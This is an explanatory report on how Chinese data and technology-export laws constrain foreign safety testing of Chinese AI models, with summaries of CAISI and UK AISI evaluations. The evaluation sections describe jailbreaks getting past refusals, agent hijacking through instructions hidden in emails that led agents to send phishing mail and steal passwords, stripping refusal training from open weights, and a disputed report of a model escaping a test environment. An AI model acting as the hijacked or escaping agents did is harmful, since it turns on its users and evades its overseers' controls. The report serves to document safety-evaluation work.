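# How Chinese data and technology-export laws limit foreign testing of Chinese AI models

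## What a model test moves across the border, and which Chinese laws apply

In AI safety, a model test examines what an AI system can do, how it behaves, and how well its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. Some governments have set up public safety institutes to do this work, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Chinese models are an obvious subject for these institutes. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) counts DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai among the important suppliers of models that anyone can download.

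Foreign testers may need material that Chinese law keeps inside the country. Typing questions into a public chatbot requires almost nothing from China, but finding out how a company trained its newest model requires records that the company has never shown to outsiders. Chinese law treats some of this material as data and some as technology, and different authorities control each.

### Three depths of testing

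API access is the shallowest kind. The tester sends requests and reads the answers, while the developer keeps the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. This is enough to measure what an ordinary user could get out of the system, such as whether it will write malware on request or how easily a disguised question gets past its refusals. The tester learns much less about what causes this behavior. The developer can put filters in front of the model, or replace it with a new version overnight, and the tester may not notice.

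A test also sends prompts in the other direction, to the developer's servers. If those servers are in China, the authorities there may be able to read the prompts. Article 35 of the Data Security Law, in the unofficial English text from Asia Growth Partners, requires organisations to cooperate when police or state-security organs need data for a national-security or criminal case. This matters even in a test that takes nothing out of China, because a safety institute's questions about pathogens or cyberattacks can themselves be sensitive.

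Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, allow much more testing. The institute can run the model on its own machines, so no prompt has to leave the building. It can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, and remove its refusals to see what it can do without them. It can also record the activity inside the network while the model answers, and repeat a test a year later on the same weights.

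The download does not include the training data, the preprocessing pipelines (the programs that clean and select those data) or the training code, which stay private, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out. A tester can count the parameters in the file but cannot tell from it how much computation the training used. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of parameters used for each token (a word or fragment of one) times the number of tokens in the training data. Outsiders depend on the developer to publish the token count. ChinaTalk cites an outside estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

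Deep access means access to non-public material: unreleased weights, source code, the computing cluster's logs, or checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from partway through training. A tester can use a series of checkpoints to see when a dangerous skill appeared. An inspector can use code and logs to check the developer's account of a training run, but the developer chooses which records to produce, so the inspector also needs a way to tell whether they are complete. Chinese law matters most for deep access because the tester needs material that the company has kept private, not just the API or downloads it already offers to everyone.

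### The laws, 2017 to 2026

China built the relevant rules in two separate lines, one for data and one for technology.

The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017, was the first of the data laws. It covers the construction, operation and use of networks in mainland China. Its heaviest duties fall on operators of critical information infrastructure, which are systems in fields such as telecommunications, energy and finance whose failure could seriously damage national security or the public interest. Regulators decide which companies belong to this group, according to *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese law firm Fangda Partners.

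The Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, grades data by the harm that a leak or misuse could do. "Important data" are those that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, and "core data" are a smaller, more strictly protected class above them. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, covers information about individuals. According to Yin and colleagues, consent is the default basis for using such information, and serious breaches can bring fines of up to 5% of the previous year's revenue. In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) relaxed the export rules for some kinds of data, but not for important data.

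The Foreign Trade Law governs technology exports, together with a more detailed set of regulations on bringing technology into and out of China. Under these, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology keep the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Prohibited technologies may not leave China, and restricted ones need a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that these rules are separate from China's regime for dual-use items, so checking only the dual-use list is not enough. The Catalogue dates from 2001. Beijing added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

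Both sets of laws changed in 2026. The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January with higher penalties and a new Article 20. Yin and colleagues report that this article commits the state to stronger risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision of AI. The revised Foreign Trade Law took effect on 1 March. On 16 October MOFCOM and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the Catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The additions were still a draft in mid-November, but one part of the announcement, interim registration, applied at once. It requires exporters to register exports of the listed technologies before they take place, until the revised Catalogue takes effect.

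### What crosses the border

A test can move eight kinds of things across the border, and the table shows how the four bodies of law apply to each. Many entries are interpretations of generally worded provisions, some of which an official could read more broadly.

| What moves | Cybersecurity Law | Data Security Law | Personal Information Protection Law | Catalogue and technology regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
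| Prompts and outputs | Seldom relevant | Only if they contain important or core data | Only if they contain personal information | The October 2026 draft leaves API use outside technology export |
| User logs | Storage in China, if the developer operates critical infrastructure | Export control if they contain important data | Applies to users in China | Seldom relevant |
| Training data | Same storage duty | Export control on important data, stricter rules for core data | Applies to any personal information in the set | Does not list the data; the draft would control models trained on important or core data |
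| Weights and checkpoints | Seldom relevant | Wide definition of "data" covers the files, but export control needs important data | Unclear, if the model can reproduce personal information | Interim registration for listed technology; a licence for the largest models under the draft |
| Source code | Seldom relevant | As for weights | Seldom relevant | Existing entries cover some algorithms; the draft adds core code of the largest models |
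| Cluster records | Storage duty if they contain important data and the developer operates critical infrastructure | Export control if they contain important data | Only for details of staff or users | Relevant if they disclose a listed training or cluster technology |
| Findings | Seldom relevant | Relevant if they reproduce important data, or if a foreign court or enforcement agency asks for them | Relevant if they quote user data | Relevant if they disclose a listed technology |
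| People | Duties attach to what they carry or view | Duties attach to what they carry or view | Duties attach to what they carry or view | Relevant if they pass on a listed technology |

Article 3 of the Data Security Law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. This definition covers a file of model weights, but it does not by itself bar the file's export. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, reports CAC's stated position that the data-export regime mainly regulates important data and personal information, and that other data may go abroad freely. For the weights of an ordinary commercial model, the technology rules will therefore usually raise harder questions than the data rules.

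The table includes people because knowledge can leave China without anyone sending a file. An engineer who explains a training method to a foreign inspector may be passing on technology. Chinese rules also count it as a data export when someone abroad opens a log stored on a server in Shanghai, even if nobody downloads anything.

The data laws can also apply to a tester who never enters China. According to Yin and colleagues, the Personal Information Protection Law covers work done abroad on the personal information of people in China if the purpose is to analyse or assess their behaviour. This could include a foreign institute studying how Chinese users talk to a chatbot. The mainland's cybersecurity laws do not apply in Hong Kong and Macau, which are separate jurisdictions.

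### Storage, data export and technology export

Data localization rules govern where data must be stored, though people often use the term for two other controls as well. Operators of critical information infrastructure must store personal information and important data inside mainland China.

Data-export controls apply both to sending data abroad and to letting people abroad access data held in China. The same file can also fall under a separate rule requiring it to be stored in China. An operator that must keep its logs in China may still send a copy abroad if it has a real business need and passes a security assessment. A developer that is not a critical-infrastructure operator may have no such storage duty under the Cybersecurity Law but still need clearance before sending important data abroad.

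Technology-export controls cover know-how. In a question-and-answer text reprinted by the Chinese technology news site ITHome, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), MOFCOM says the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to abroad. Article 16 of the Foreign Trade Law allows technology to enter and leave China freely unless another law or regulation provides otherwise, but Article 17 still requires the parties to register the contract for such freely traded technology. Article 20 provides for the Catalogue and also lets MOFCOM, with the approval of the State Council (China's cabinet), temporarily restrict a technology that the Catalogue does not list. Article 21 requires a licence for restricted technology.

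A law-firm commentary, Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), describes a company that trains a model in China on important data, then delivers only the weights to a customer abroad. Even though the training data never leave China, under the October 2026 draft the company would still have to check whether the model itself needs a licence.

Suppose a foreign institute asks a Chinese developer for a month of chat logs and an unreleased checkpoint of the same model. The logs raise questions about personal information and perhaps important data, which CAC regulates. The checkpoint may contain listed technology, which MOFCOM regulates. Clearance for the logs would not cover the checkpoint. If the developer operates critical infrastructure, it must also keep the original logs in China, even if it is allowed to send a copy abroad.

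Article 38 of the revised Foreign Trade Law links China's data and technology-export laws by giving traders a general duty to obey data-security rules. The September 2025 draft went further and would have listed illegally supplying important data to foreigners as a forbidden trade practice. The side-by-side texts in *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2025) show that lawmakers dropped that clause.

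### Who decides

Four authorities matter most to a tester:

- CAC decides whether important data, and personal information in large volumes, may go abroad.
- MOFCOM decides, with the science ministry, what the Catalogue lists, and it runs interim registration.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, decides with MOFCOM whether foreign investments pass a national-security review. ChinaTalk reports that it led the review that reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI startup that had moved to Singapore.
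- The Ministry of State Security and its local organs decide when a national-security case requires access to data, subject to what Article 35 of the Data Security Law calls strict approval procedures.

Each industry's regulator draws up the lists of important data for its own field, so CAC does not decide alone what counts. Cory, drawing on work by the legal scholar Jamie Horsley, describes CAC as both a state agency and a Communist Party body, formally listed under the party's Central Committee. He argues that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a CAC decision follows regulatory policy or party direction.

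### The reasons for the rules, and the objections

MOFCOM justifies the October 2026 draft mostly by the risk of misuse. It warns that non-state groups could use AI that generates and mutates malicious code to attack critical infrastructure or defence systems, and it says the controls should keep AI under human control. Much of this reasoning resembles that of an AI safety institute. The ministry adds that other major economies also control such exports. This claim has some support, as ChinaTalk notes that the draft's threshold of 10^26 FLOP matches the figure in a 2023 US executive order and California's SB 53.

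The case for the data laws rests more on sovereignty. Article 1 of the Data Security Law lists national sovereignty, security and development interests among its purposes. Article 36 addresses foreign laws that reach into China by forbidding organisations and individuals there to give data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities without approval from the competent Chinese authority. Article 2 weakens Beijing's objection to what its policy papers call "long-arm jurisdiction", because it provides for liability when data processing abroad harms China's security or public interests.

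Critics make two main complaints. One is that Beijing can use the controls as leverage. ChinaTalk describes the recent Catalogue as, in effect, a list of technologies in which Chinese dominance gives Beijing a hold over other countries. The revised Foreign Trade Law leaves plenty of room for such use, since Article 18 now lists twelve grounds for restricting trade, the last of which covers any "other" need. A rule can serve both security and bargaining, so this complaint and MOFCOM's stated reasons could both be true.

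The other complaint is that the rules are opaque. Cory told the US commission, which advises Congress on China, that firms must classify their data, store them locally and seek approval to move them, while no independent court can review the state's own access. He also said the national definition of important data is loose enough for officials to apply it to commercial data after the fact. Cory was arguing for a tougher American policy, and he conceded that public evidence cannot settle whether Beijing deliberately uses its companies' expansion abroad to collect data. But his point about the definition does not depend on anyone's intentions. Both an institute that wants to study a training set and the developer may be unable to tell for certain beforehand whether the set contains important data.

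### A ban, or a matter of permission?

None of the articles above mentions safety testing. Outright prohibitions are fairly narrow and cover the prohibited entries in the Catalogue, to which the draft would add models that provide services after training on core data. Much of the rest sets conditions, such as a licence, a security assessment or an approval. Article 11 of the Data Security Law also commits the state to promoting secure and free flows of data across borders.

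Early evidence from interim registration also suggests that officials will allow some exports. On 22 October 2026, a social-media account of China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered without trouble and gone on to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media made this claim six days after the registration duty began, and it concerns companies pursuing their own business. It doesn't indicate how officials would treat a request to show an unreleased checkpoint to a foreign government body. MOFCOM named open-source releases, joint research using overseas resources and work on international standards among the AI exports that would get easier treatment under the draft, but it did not name government safety tests.

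For each task, a tester needs to know whether Chinese law forbids it or requires official permission and, if permission is possible, which office can give it and on what terms.

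## Testing a public Chinese model from abroad

A foreign institute can test much of what Chinese developers offer without asking anyone in China. It can download published weights or buy API access. The Straits Times reports that the October 2026 draft does not cover open-source technology that is already public or online use by customers abroad. The American and British institutes have tested several Chinese models since 2025 with no reported help from the developers, and they have published much of their method.

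### Choosing a version and a place to run it

The tester first has to decide which version of a model to test, since one name can cover several files. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantization), which makes the model cheaper to run and sometimes slightly worse. For GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, CAISI chose the version with 8-bit weights over the one with 16-bit weights because Z.ai itself seemed to serve the 8-bit version to its users. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also reports that CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics. Without such a check, a tester could mistake a configuration error for a weakness in the model. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's own mathematics tests without an answer format that Z.ai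 recommends.

The tester then chooses whether to host the model or call it through the developer's API. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never saw the prompts. Keeping prompts private also protects the tests, because a developer that has seen the questions can train its next model on them. Hosting also lets the tester fine-tune the model and test it under realistic conditions. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, notes that users from hobbyists to global firms run open models outside the developer's API and adapt them.

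The main drawback is size. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has at least 2 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take up at least two terabytes of memory, far more than a single chip can hold.

Testing a model through its developer's API requires no hardware to run the model and covers the service customers use, including any filters around the model. CAISI did not query the APIs of Z.ai or DeepSeek, and it warns that testing them might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. However, prompts sent to an API may pass through China, and the developer can ban the tester's account or change the model during the test.

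Some testers may prefer a third company's servers. The American chipmaker NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* page, for example, documents an earlier Moonshot model that NVIDIA offers through its own API. Using NVIDIA's servers keeps the prompts away from Moonshot, but the tester has to trust NVIDIA's configuration and still doesn't see Moonshot's own filters.

The two main methods are testing downloaded weights, which shows what the model can do, and testing through the API, which shows what the developer's safeguards stop, so an institute with enough money would use both. None of the government tests below compares the two methods on the same model.

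### From scores to months

A score of 44% means little by itself, so the institutes run the same tests on American models. CAISI combines the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Model *i* has ability θᵢ, task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

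pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI put that model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI expresses a gap in months by finding the American model with a similar ability and counting back to its release.

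The comparison also depends on how the tester handles safeguards. American companies train their models to refuse some requests and also add separate filters. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI measured the American models' abilities with those filters off, so that a blocked answer would not count as a failure. It measured their safeguards with the filters on, as the public gets them. GLM-5.2 ran without added filters throughout, as it would for someone who had downloaded it.

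### How far behind the American frontier

CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, close to GPT-5. DeepSeek's figures suggested a lag of about two months. The main difference between the two evaluations is which tests they used. On the public science test GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Public tests can leak into a model's training data, and developers choose which results to publish. CAISI's figures do not show how much each of these factors contributes to the difference between the two estimates.

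CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, had overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Its cyber abilities were closer to the frontier and matched those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same match in its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts per task. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest require ten or more years in the field. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out five months before V4-Pro.

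AISI also ran both models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model released seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model can stall from poor planning as well as a lack of hacking skill. AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months from the two kinds of test, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

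These numbers apply only to cyber tasks. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to them, and it does not claim that later open models will match the large jump American models made in April 2026. Price may matter as much as the gap, because an attacker with a fixed budget could afford many more attempts with a weaker but cheaper model. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised rates, one full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

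Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with the best American models but did not close it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must turn each of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in this assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's own, published six days earlier, so differences of a few points deserve little weight.

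In "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not apply to well-defended networks. Frontier Security, an American firm, later reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment built with AISI's free software. According to Insurance Journal (2026), AISI took no part in that test, and an AISI representative said that the firm had offered no evidence and that the problems came from how the firm had configured the tool.

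### Safeguards, hijacking and censorship

Early results on safeguards were poor. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets round a model's refusals. With this jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American reference models answered 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

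CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which attackers hide instructions in an email or other material that an AI agent reads during a task, to make the agent work for them. Agents built on R1-0528 followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

GLM-5.2 did considerably better nine months later. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks against it, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to design attacks for each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. It also refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI set it, which involve much the same skills without the openly criminal wording. It answered sensitive biology questions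 less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

These figures are a lower bound on what a determined user could get, because CAISI tested every model with its refusal training in place, and anyone with the weights can remove that training. The institutes could have removed it too and measured how much more each model would do, but neither CAISI's assessment nor AISI's study includes that experiment.

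Running the weights also helps to explain political censorship. NIST reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI ran the models locally (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*), so the behaviour probably comes from the models themselves and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of this behaviour.

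### How the testers got the models

| Tester | Models | Published | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (CAISI) | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Weights, run locally |
| CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Open-weight model; CAISI refers readers to its DeepSeek evaluation for the method |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Weights, on cloud chips |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Weights, on CAISI's cloud servers |
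| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | Not through the developers' own services |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Before the weights were public; host not named |

The institutes report no cooperation from the Chinese developers in any of these tests. When CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt and settings, it could take them from Z.ai's published materials.

Kimi K3 is the unclear case, because the two institutes that tested it did not say who hosted the model or whether Moonshot had helped. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) points out that until then outsiders could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves. The institutes published their results on 23 July and wrote that the "hosting setup" had limited them to a selection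 of tests. As a result, their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. AISI had said that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights came out. Moonshot released them, but by late November the list of posts on AISI's website included no such test.

### Are tests by a rival government fair?

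A Chinese developer could object that, in CAISI's tests, the American government is grading its own country's competitors. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees CAISI, made that objection easier to raise when the DeepSeek results came out. He presented them as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Chinese state media portray American technology controls as an attempt to build an "AI Iron Curtain", according to The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI*.

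The published methods address much of the objection. CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, so it could not drop the tests on which the model did well. It also used the Chinese developers' recommended settings. Several of its findings favour the Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. A laboratory in Beijing can download the same weights and repeat the public tests. AISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, which lends some support to CAISI's cyber estimate, though the two institutes work closely together and Britain is an American ally.

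The objection is stronger on three points. First, CAISI's software-engineering, hijacking and safeguard results rely on private tests that outsiders cannot check. Second, the choice of subject can be one-sided. CAISI measured how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's narratives but published no matching results for American official narratives. Third, the safeguard tests compared American models that had their commercial filters with Chinese models that had none. This comparison is fair for someone who plans to download GLM-5.2, but it is weak evidence about Z.ai's own service, which may have filters that CAISI never tested. Lutnick's summary omits this limit, which CAISI discloses.

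The measurements look more reliable than the politics around them would suggest, and broad verdicts about "Chinese AI" call for the most caution. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that governing powerful AI will depend more on technically credible institutions than on competition between countries, and names AISI as an example. Tests of Chinese models would be more credible if a Chinese laboratory repeated some of them and published the results.

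### What a public model does not reveal

The biggest gap is in timing. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment a month after Z.ai had released the weights. According to AISI's study, once a model is open, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, block users or withdraw it. Foreign testers can then warn network defenders, but they can't prevent a dangerous model's release. Moonshot planned to release its model's weights eleven days after launch, which gave testers a short period in which a warning could still have affected the release.

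American developers have given the institutes access to models before release. AISI's posts include joint British and American tests of OpenAI's o1 and an Anthropic model before their release in 2024, and work on a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 in 2025. They include no comparable test with a Chinese developer.

Foreign testers also cannot see the training data. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K2 Thinking lists the collection and labelling of the model's training data as undisclosed. DeepSeek has said somewhat more in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, stating that it trained the base version of its V3 model only on web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A foreign tester with the weights has no reliable way to confirm this account or find out what the company left out.

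An API test can show that a company's safeguards blocked a request, but not whether a filter or the model blocked it, whether staff review suspicious accounts, or what the company does when it finds an attack.

### Closed flagships and weakened releases

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 but did not release its weights, as it had done for earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Foreign testers can still buy API access, which Alibaba prices for Singapore and Virginia, but they can't fine-tune the full model, inspect its internals or keep a fixed copy. According to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, Alibaba had not published a technical report or model card with more detail. It has promised smaller open-weight versions, but testing those will give only limited information about the 2.4-trillion-parameter model.

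Other developers still release their models, but with reduced capabilities. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson wrote in November 2026 that Tencent had removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They link these decisions to the October export proposal, but there were other reasons for caution. The security company CrowdStrike had just reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Alibaba may simply want to sell Qwen4-Max without competition from companies that host it more cheaply.

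It is too early to call this a general retreat from open weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 openly in August after security reviews, and Xi Jinping pledged support for open-source models in July. Developers will probably keep releasing smaller models openly, whatever they do with their flagships.

Weakening a model before an irreversible release is a sensible safety precaution if the effect lasts. AISI reported in October that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, but that the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Foreign institutes could check whether the same is true of Hy4 by fine-tuning a downloaded copy on cyber material and measuring how quickly its cyber skills return.

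However, the reductions make low scores harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, lists cybersecurity among the fields in which recent Chinese releases fall short of expectations. Deliberate weakening would produce the same scores as a real lag. To tell the two apart, a tester would need the version from before the reduction, which the developer has not published.

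## Getting data out of China for a test

To learn how people use a Chinese chatbot, what its safety staff have caught, or what the developer trained it on, a tester needs records from the developer, such as user conversations, safety logs (records of blocked requests and suspended accounts) or samples of the training data. Published weights and API access do not provide this information. The developer is the exporter, so it must obtain any clearance. The foreign institute signs a contract and accepts limits on what it may do with the records.

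CAC's export rules cover important data and personal information. The developer checks the material for each to determine which procedure, if any, it must follow.

### Looking at data from abroad

Letting a foreign institute read data through a remote login counts as an export, even if the data stay in China. In its answers to the press on the new security assessment in July 2022, CAC applied the term to any data stored in China that organisations or people abroad can access or call up. Because being able to open the data is enough, the developer should have its clearance before it gives the institute a password.

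Whether remote access needs clearance depends partly on what the remote user can see. If a system in Shanghai returned only totals, such as the number of requests the model refused last month, probably no personal information would leave China. If it displayed the refused requests themselves, the developer would need the same clearance as for sending a copy.

### Core and important data

The developer must first find out whether the material contains core or important data. Article 21 of the Data Security Law, in the text from Asia Growth Partners, defines core data as data relating to national security, the national economy, people's livelihoods and critical public interests. It also requires regions and government departments to draw up catalogues of important data for their own fields. Under Article 31, operators of critical information infrastructure follow the Cybersecurity Law when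 they export important data, and other companies follow rules that CAC writes with other departments. Both need a CAC security assessment.

Core data have no comparable export procedure. CAC's assessment measures mention only important data and personal information, and National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026) notes that even the rules for assessing the risks of handling core data have not yet been issued. A developer that found core data in a training set would have little reason to risk sending them to a foreign tester.

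A national standard from 2024 gives general criteria for the catalogues of important data. Companies must identify and declare any important data they hold. According to Asia Growth Partners, Article 29 of the network-data regulation, in force since January 2025, requires the authorities to notify the company or publish the result once they confirm that data are important.

How easily companies can export data depends partly on how detailed a catalogue is, as the rules on car data show. Earlier rules defined some kinds of important car data by their nature alone, without thresholds or links to particular uses. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *行稳致远*, a note from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, that companies therefore struggled to export data with little bearing on national security, even for legitimate business reasons. In January 2026 eight government bodies issued a guide with more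 specific criteria.

A chatbot's safety logs could contain data listed in such a catalogue. The Beijing Municipal Government's export list for its free-trade zone classifies undisclosed serious vulnerabilities in cars and connected-car products as important data, along with the security plans and system layouts of critical transport infrastructure. If a user pasted an unpatched flaw in a car's software into a chatbot and asked for an attack, the log of that request might qualify. Cyber misuse is one of the things a safety institute would most want to study, so this problem could come up often.

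A company that holds important data has duties even before it exports any. It must assess the risks before it shares the data with another organisation. It must also carry out a full risk assessment every year and report it to the authorities, following measures in force since 20 August 2026. National Law Review reports that the authorities share these assessments with the public-security and state-security organs. A developer that handles personal information about more than 10 million people has some of the same duties, such as appointing a data-security officer, but the article that imposes them does not classify its users' chats as important data.

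### When nobody has classified the data

Chinese regulators have issued guidance on important data or data exports for cars, finance, telecommunications, shipping and biopharmaceuticals. None of these guides is a catalogue of AI training data, but a training set collected from the web may contain material from all of these fields.

Under Article 2 of CAC's March 2024 provisions, a company need not apply for an assessment of data as important data unless a department or region has notified it, or announced publicly, that the data are important (*Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, translated by Hao, 2024). CAC went further in May 2025, saying that companies have no duty to classify and report important data until their regulator issues identification rules or tells them to start, according to Mondaq's *One key take away from FAQ on cross-border data transfers*.

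CAC also exempts companies from administrative penalties if they did not recognise important data in this situation. According to Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer in April and May* (2025), if the authorities later tell a company that it holds such data, the company has two months from the notice to apply for a security assessment if it wants to keep exporting them.

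A developer can therefore usually treat a sample of ordinary web text as unclassified, because there is no list for AI. But the published lists for cars and finance still apply to any data they cover, so the developer would have to search the sample for such data. This is feasible for a few thousand documents but very hard for a whole training set.

After a later notice, the tester would also be holding copies abroad of data that China now considers important. The contract should settle beforehand whether the tester must delete those copies and whether it may keep results already derived from them.

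### Personal information in chats and training text

The developer next looks for personal information. The export thresholds are much lower for sensitive personal information, which includes medical details, biometrics, religious beliefs, financial accounts and a person's whereabouts.

Health details are harder to find in chat logs than in a customer database, where they might sit in one column that the developer can delete. Chat users mention an illness in the middle of a question about travel, or paste in a relative's test results. To count the people affected, the developer has to run software over the conversations and have staff check the results for mistakes. Training text is similarly hard to check, and it includes people who never used the product, since web pages name doctors, patients and officials.

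The thresholds are set by number of people, not messages. Under Beijing's list, each person counts once, however many records concern them. The count resets every 1 January and includes everyone whose information the developer has exported that year, so transfers to a foreign cloud company or customer-service contractor count towards the same total as a safety test.

### Which route applies

Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law provides three main routes for exporting personal information: a CAC security assessment, a standard contract with the foreign recipient, or certification by an approved body. The March 2024 provisions set the current thresholds, replacing those in the 2022 assessment measures.

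| What the developer exports in a calendar year | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Any important data | CAC security assessment |
| Any personal information, if the developer operates critical infrastructure | CAC security assessment, unless an exemption applies |
| Non-sensitive information on 1 million people or more | CAC security assessment |
| Sensitive information on 10,000 people or more | CAC security assessment |
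| Non-sensitive information on 100,000 to just under 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Only non-sensitive information, on fewer than 100,000 people | Exempt from all three routes, unless the developer operates critical infrastructure |

Other exemptions depend on the purpose. A company may export personal information without using any of the three routes when the export is necessary to carry out a contract with the person concerned, to manage employees across borders under lawful workplace rules, or to protect someone's life, health or property in an emergency. Data from academic cooperation are also exempt, but only if they contain no personal information or important data.

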